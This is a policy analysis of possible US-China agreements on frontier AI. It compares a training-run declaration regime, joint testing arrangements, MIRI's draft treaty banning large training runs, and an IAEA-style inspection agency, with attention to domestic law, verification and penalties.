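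## What kind of agreement could both systems adopt, carry out and check?

Neither government seems ready to hold back its best model, so a first agreement would have to require less. Daley describes one in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and would forbid undeclared runs above that amount. Companies could still train models of any size. Both governments might want this if they expect the race to continue and worry about surprises, since a country that suddenly finds itself behind may have to start an expensive crash programme.

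Daley does not name the amount, but the governments could choose 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which already appears in both countries' rules, and 30 days' notice. National laws would bind laboratories, cloud companies and the owners of large data centres, and require them to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A secretariat run by both governments would compare the declarations with lists of chips, and ask to visit a site if they didn't match.

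### A declaration agreement in both systems

Bold type marks the step most likely to fail in each country.

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Executive agreement | State Council approval, or ratification if the agreement conflicts with existing law |
| Domestic law | **Probably a new act of Congress** | An order from one or more ministries |
| Responsible agency | Commerce Department, advised by CAISI | No obvious choice |
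| Duties on companies | Declare runs, keep records, admit inspectors | The same |
| Military projects | Bare notice of each run | Bare notice of each run |
| Inspection | Owner's consent or a judge's warrant | **Foreigners' access to sensitive sites** |
| Suspected breach | The company may fight an order to stop | Leaders can stop a company quickly if they want to |
| New leader | Can leave the agreement, but the law remains | Can stay in the agreement and stop cooperating |

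Trump could probably sign this agreement without the Senate, because a duty to announce commercial training runs doesn't obviously limit armaments. Making companies obey it would be harder. Biden's 2023 order imposed similar duties. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), developers had to report training runs above a set threshold and cloud companies had to report very large clusters, but no independent technical system checked the reported figures. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. A president would have trouble justifying the use of that law to collect information for Beijing.

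Congress is where the agreement would most likely fail. It might pass a law requiring companies to report large training runs to the US government. But members who would let the Commerce Department see OpenAI's training schedule may strongly object to sending it to Beijing, and companies that dislike regulation could make the same objection.

A Chinese ministry could impose the duty almost at once, but it is less clear which ministry would be in charge. The industry ministry runs the office for the chemical weapons treaty, but several bodies would claim responsibility for AI. In the United States, the Commerce Department is the natural choice because it already handles chemical declarations and chip controls and includes CAISI.

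At first, China would learn more than the United States. The largest Chinese runs have used only about a fifth of the threshold, so China's list might be empty even if it were honest, while American companies would have runs to declare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that frontier training computation doubles about every six months. At that pace, Chinese runs would reach the threshold in about 14 months, though chip restrictions could delay this considerably. American negotiators would probably ask for a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> instead, which would cover the largest Chinese runs. But it would also require many more declarations from American companies, and Beijing would have little reason to agree to it.

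The rule also has to define what counts as one run. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train a basic model and another 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to improve its reasoning. Together the two stages exceed the threshold, but neither does alone. A company could also split a run among several cloud providers or rent chips in a third country. Daley notes that a real agreement would need help from other countries that host chips. The rule would also miss some advances, because a developer can make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing time to think about each answer.

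Military projects are harder still. If the agreement exempted them, each government could hide a training run by moving it to an army laboratory. As a compromise, each government could declare when a military run will start without disclosing its location or purpose. The other government could check these declarations only with its own spies and satellites, though congressional intelligence committees might at least notice a false American one.

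For commercial sites, the United States could copy its chemical weapons law, which requires inspectors to get the owner's consent or a warrant. New equipment may eventually limit how much inspectors have to see. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices that record a digital fingerprint of all the data entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later demand some of the original data and check that it matches the fingerprint. The design does not need a processor that both governments trust, and a small team of engineers could probably build a demonstration device in a few months. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often replace such equipment until it works.

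China would probably find physical access the hardest part to accept, because of what inspectors would learn about its chips. The most suspicious sites might also belong to the armed forces, and only Xi could order both a civilian ministry and a general to admit inspectors. Chinese officials would have reason to refuse, since letting in a spy could send them to prison and turning inspectors away would risk only a diplomatic complaint.

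### Can anyone respond in time?

Suppose American satellite images show a busy Chinese data centre that could be carrying out an undeclared training run. Washington asks about it, and Beijing replies two weeks later that the chips are serving customers. The secretariat requests a visit, and the two sides spend a month arguing about which rooms the inspectors may enter. If a three-month run was already half finished when the images were taken, the model is ready before the inspectors arrive.

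Daley says catching a training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Daley therefore wants checks during training, a fast process for challenges, and penalties that increase with how serious the breach is, such as extra inspections or a suspension of market access. The two governments would agree on these in advance.

If each government had a veto over the secretariat, the secretariat could not deliver a verdict. Each government would instead have to judge the evidence itself and remain free to apply the agreed penalty. An American company accused of a breach might keep training while its lawyers fought an order to stop, unless Congress had required it to stop first and appeal afterwards.

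Neither government needs much trust in the other's next leader to accept this agreement. A country that has halted its AI development could fall behind if its rival quits, but a country that has only declared its training runs will have given away little more than some information, most of which soon goes out of date. A new American president could stop sending declarations to Beijing in January 2029, but American companies would still have to report to Washington unless Congress repealed the law.

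### Three other plans

The Asia Society expects a looser agreement than Daley's. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want a far stricter one, and have drafted a full treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

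| | Layered channels (Asia Society) | Draft treaty (MIRI) | Inspection agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Understandings between governments | Treaty with no end date | International agency, backed by an agreement on chips |
| Domestic law | None needed at first | Bans on large training runs and some research | Rules on frontier AI that the agency certifies |
| Who runs it | Testing bodies, under diplomats and security officials | A council of the two governments, with a technical body | Agency staff and national regulators |
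| Threshold | None | Approval above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, ban above 10<sup>24</sup> | Extra scrutiny above 10<sup>26</sup>, rising over time |
| Military projects | No set rule | Covered, with lighter checks | Exempt, if the agency follows the nuclear model |
| Inspection | None | Constant at declared sites | Audits of data centres |
| Breach | No agreed penalty | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Loss of chip imports |
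| Leaving | At any time | 12 months' notice, and surrender or disabling of chips | Loss of chip imports |

### Testing together

The Asia Society expects the talks to produce a set of loosely connected arrangements over at least one or two years, though its forecast is partly a recommendation. Diplomats and security officials would oversee expert bodies that compare how they test models. The two governments would then add narrow confidence-building measures, first on cyberattacks and biological weapons and, in the most optimistic case, later on loss of control and AI that improves itself.

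For example, CAISI and a Chinese laboratory might agree on a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen more contagious. Each would run it on its own country's models. Their governments might then promise to warn each other if a company released a model that failed. The agreement would not require either government to withdraw the model.

Both systems could adopt this plan easily because it requires no vote in Congress and no foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres. It resembles the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described in November, according to The Straits Times. It also sets no threshold that would trigger action and no penalty for breaking a promise, and it addresses last the risks that most worry people who fear extinction.

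Joint testing could still help prepare for a stronger agreement. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the nuclear test ban treaty. An AI group would have to work much faster. Daley suggests short rounds of tests, which could begin as unofficial exercises or as parallel ones in each country. If testers from both countries had already worked together to try to find a hidden training run, politicians would find it harder to invent technical objections later.

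### A ban, with inspectors in the data centres

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty that would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. It would ban any new training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Many older models already exceed that limit, so the treaty would limit further training of them to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten found that other proposals set the limit for training runs as high as 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit.

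The main rules would work like this:

1. Within 120 days, each country finds every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and puts it in a declared facility.
2. Inspectors monitor the chips there. If they can't tell what a chip is doing, its owner has to switch it off.
3. A developer who wants to train a model with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP submits its code and data, and uses only approved methods. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both agree in writing.
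4. Governments also ban research that would make training much more efficient, because otherwise developers could build dangerous models within the limits.

The 16-chip limit is meant to make cheating slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that someone with 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP but two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Finding every group of chips just above that size would be extremely difficult, and they admit that even a group of 100 may be hard to find.

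A government with a complaint gets a reply within 36 hours and an explanation within five days. It can also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, which the host country must open within 24 hours. But the council has to approve the inspection by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China. If the United States suspected that China had a secret laboratory, China could block the inspection.

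By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council vote to stop it within 12 hours. If a council of only two governments used the same rule, neither could block an inspection of its own territory. That would make the treaty much stronger, but perhaps also much harder to sign. The draft partly makes up for its weakness by giving both governments all the technical body's data and letting each run its own investigations.

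If a country kept trying to build superintelligence, others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Treaty members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. The threat of attack might deter a small country outside the treaty, but carrying it out against China or the United States would be very dangerous because both have nuclear weapons and the attack could start a nuclear war.

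Besides needing two-thirds of the Senate, the treaty would face other obstacles in American law. Owners of chips the government seized could demand compensation, and researchers could argue that the ban on publishing their ideas violates their right to free speech. The closest precedent for that ban is a 1979 case in which the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such a ban was constitutional.

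Chinese leaders would face fewer legal obstacles and might like some of the terms. The treaty would freeze the race while the United States was ahead, but it would stop the American lead from growing and give Beijing an equal vote over the future of AI. In return, China would have to let American inspectors work in its data centres and interview its researchers. It would also have to accept other members offering asylum to Chinese whistleblowers, an offer the security services would probably see as an invitation to defect.

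Scher and colleagues accept that under this treaty the US would give up its technological lead and secrets might leak, but they think racing to superintelligence is worse. They know that neither government wants the treaty now, so they describe six stages that could lead up to it and go beyond it. The second stage, which comes before any ban, includes notice of large training runs, so Daley's agreement could be a step towards MIRI's.

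### An atomic energy agency for AI

Under the nuclear system, countries declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check that it is where it should be. The agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to watch sites between visits. If its board finds that a country has broken the rules, it can report the country to the UN Security Council.

Belfield wants an International AI Agency to grow out of the existing cooperation among national AI testing institutes. Each country would first regulate its own developers, who would tell the government before a frontier training run and later have to show that it was safe enough. The agency would check the national rules and eventually try out inspections of data centres. It would also help countries benefit from AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear power. Under a separate agreement, only countries with certified rules could import advanced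 chips.

This arrangement fits the two political systems rather well. The agency could certify an American statute and a Chinese ministerial order as equivalent if both imposed the same requirements on companies. But Belfield wrote in September 2024, when Biden's order was still in force. The United States might not qualify for certification now, because no federal law requires developers to give notice of their training runs.

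The nuclear system is also weakest at checking the major powers, which an AI agency would have to do. The United States and China are two of the five countries recognised as nuclear-weapon states by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they choose which of their civilian sites the IAEA may inspect. Both can also veto punishment by the Security Council. The IAEA has mostly checked weaker countries on behalf of powers that exempted themselves.

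Access to chips would be a strong incentive for most countries, but threatening to cut off the United States wouldn't work, because American companies design the chips. China already can't buy the best ones. If joining the agreement allowed it to buy them, Beijing would have a better reason to admit inspectors than most proposals give it. But Washington would have to relax the export controls that protect its lead, and it could lose that lead before the inspections had been shown to work.

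The two governments also disagree about whether such a body should exist. Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role, as Yeni Şafak reported, but in September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. Even if both governments supported the agency, it would be slow to set up. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency in December 1953, and it wasn't established until 1957. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades.

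### Design choices and what they cost

The two countries can use different kinds of law, but their rules need to make companies do the same things from the same date, using the same definitions. China could issue an order when Congress passed an act, and the two could take effect together. Beijing would have to wait for the slower American system, and the rules could still diverge later if an American court narrowed the act or a Chinese ministry reinterpreted the order.

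If China cheated, US law should still require American laboratories to report to Washington, but it should let the president stop sharing the reports with Beijing. Congress might also want the whole law to lapse in that case, but Washington would then stop receiving these reports just when the race had become more dangerous.

While they wait, the governments could take steps that need no ratification. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, without a treaty. Trump could likewise ask American companies to declare their next large training runs voluntarily, and offer to share the dates if Xi ordered Chinese companies to do the same. But the 1991 pledges included no inspections, and the United States later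 accused Russia of not keeping all its promises. A voluntary American list would also be incomplete if any company refused to take part.

An agreement should name the agency responsible in each country, so that a question about a suspicious data centre goes to someone who has to answer it. The agency would need technical staff and the power to demand records. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires every member to name a national authority. Beijing would have to decide who is in charge of frontier AI, which might delay an agreement but would be useful in itself. Naming the Commerce Department as the US agency would reduce trust, because it also restricts chip exports to China, and Chinese companies would suspect that anything they tell it will be used to write the next export rule.

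Thresholds need a date for revision, but the proposals disagree about whether the thresholds should rise or fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year and 10<sup>25</sup> in two, so a threshold meant to prevent dangerous models has to fall. Belfield expects the threshold to rise, so that it continues to cover only the few largest runs.

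Rising and falling thresholds suit different agreements. A declaration agreement is meant to warn governments about unusually powerful new models, so its threshold could rise as the most advanced models improve. A ban has to stop anyone from reaching a dangerous capability, so its threshold must fall as that capability becomes cheaper to develop. If negotiators meant to turn a declaration agreement into a ban, they would eventually have to start lowering the threshold and bring many smaller companies under the rules.

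It also matters what happens if the two governments can't agree on a revision. Under MIRI's treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. A threshold that fell automatically every year unless both governments voted to keep it would be safer. But it would give officials a power that senators may not want to hand over, and secret runs would become harder to find as the permitted size fell.

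The same thinking applies to penalties. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a "snapback" provision that would restore UN sanctions after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no country could use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month over Russian and Chinese objections. A US-China agreement could similarly suspend some trade benefits unless the accused government opened the suspected site within, say, five days.

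Automatic penalties reduce the temptation to ignore a breach for the sake of good relations. But a false alarm could damage trade between the two countries, and either government could use a weak accusation as an excuse to impose tariffs it already wanted. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths. Starting with small penalties, such as an extra inspection, would make mistakes less harmful but would do less to deter a government that thought one secret training run could win the AI race.

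The declaration agreement, which would begin with reciprocal voluntary steps and later be backed by law, seems to be the most demanding of these plans that both countries might adopt soon. It is more useful than an exchange of testing methods because it creates duties that someone can break. But each government could comply fully while its companies trained larger and more dangerous models every few months, with 30 days' notice each time. The agreement might also delay stronger measures if leaders cited it as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

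The agencies, chip lists and definitions created for a declaration system would be useful for a later limit on training, but they would not give either government a reason to want that limit. In MIRI's staged plan, governments move from declaring large training runs to banning them when their leaders become frightened enough of superintelligence. A well-run declaration system could help bring about that change only if what it revealed alarmed those leaders.
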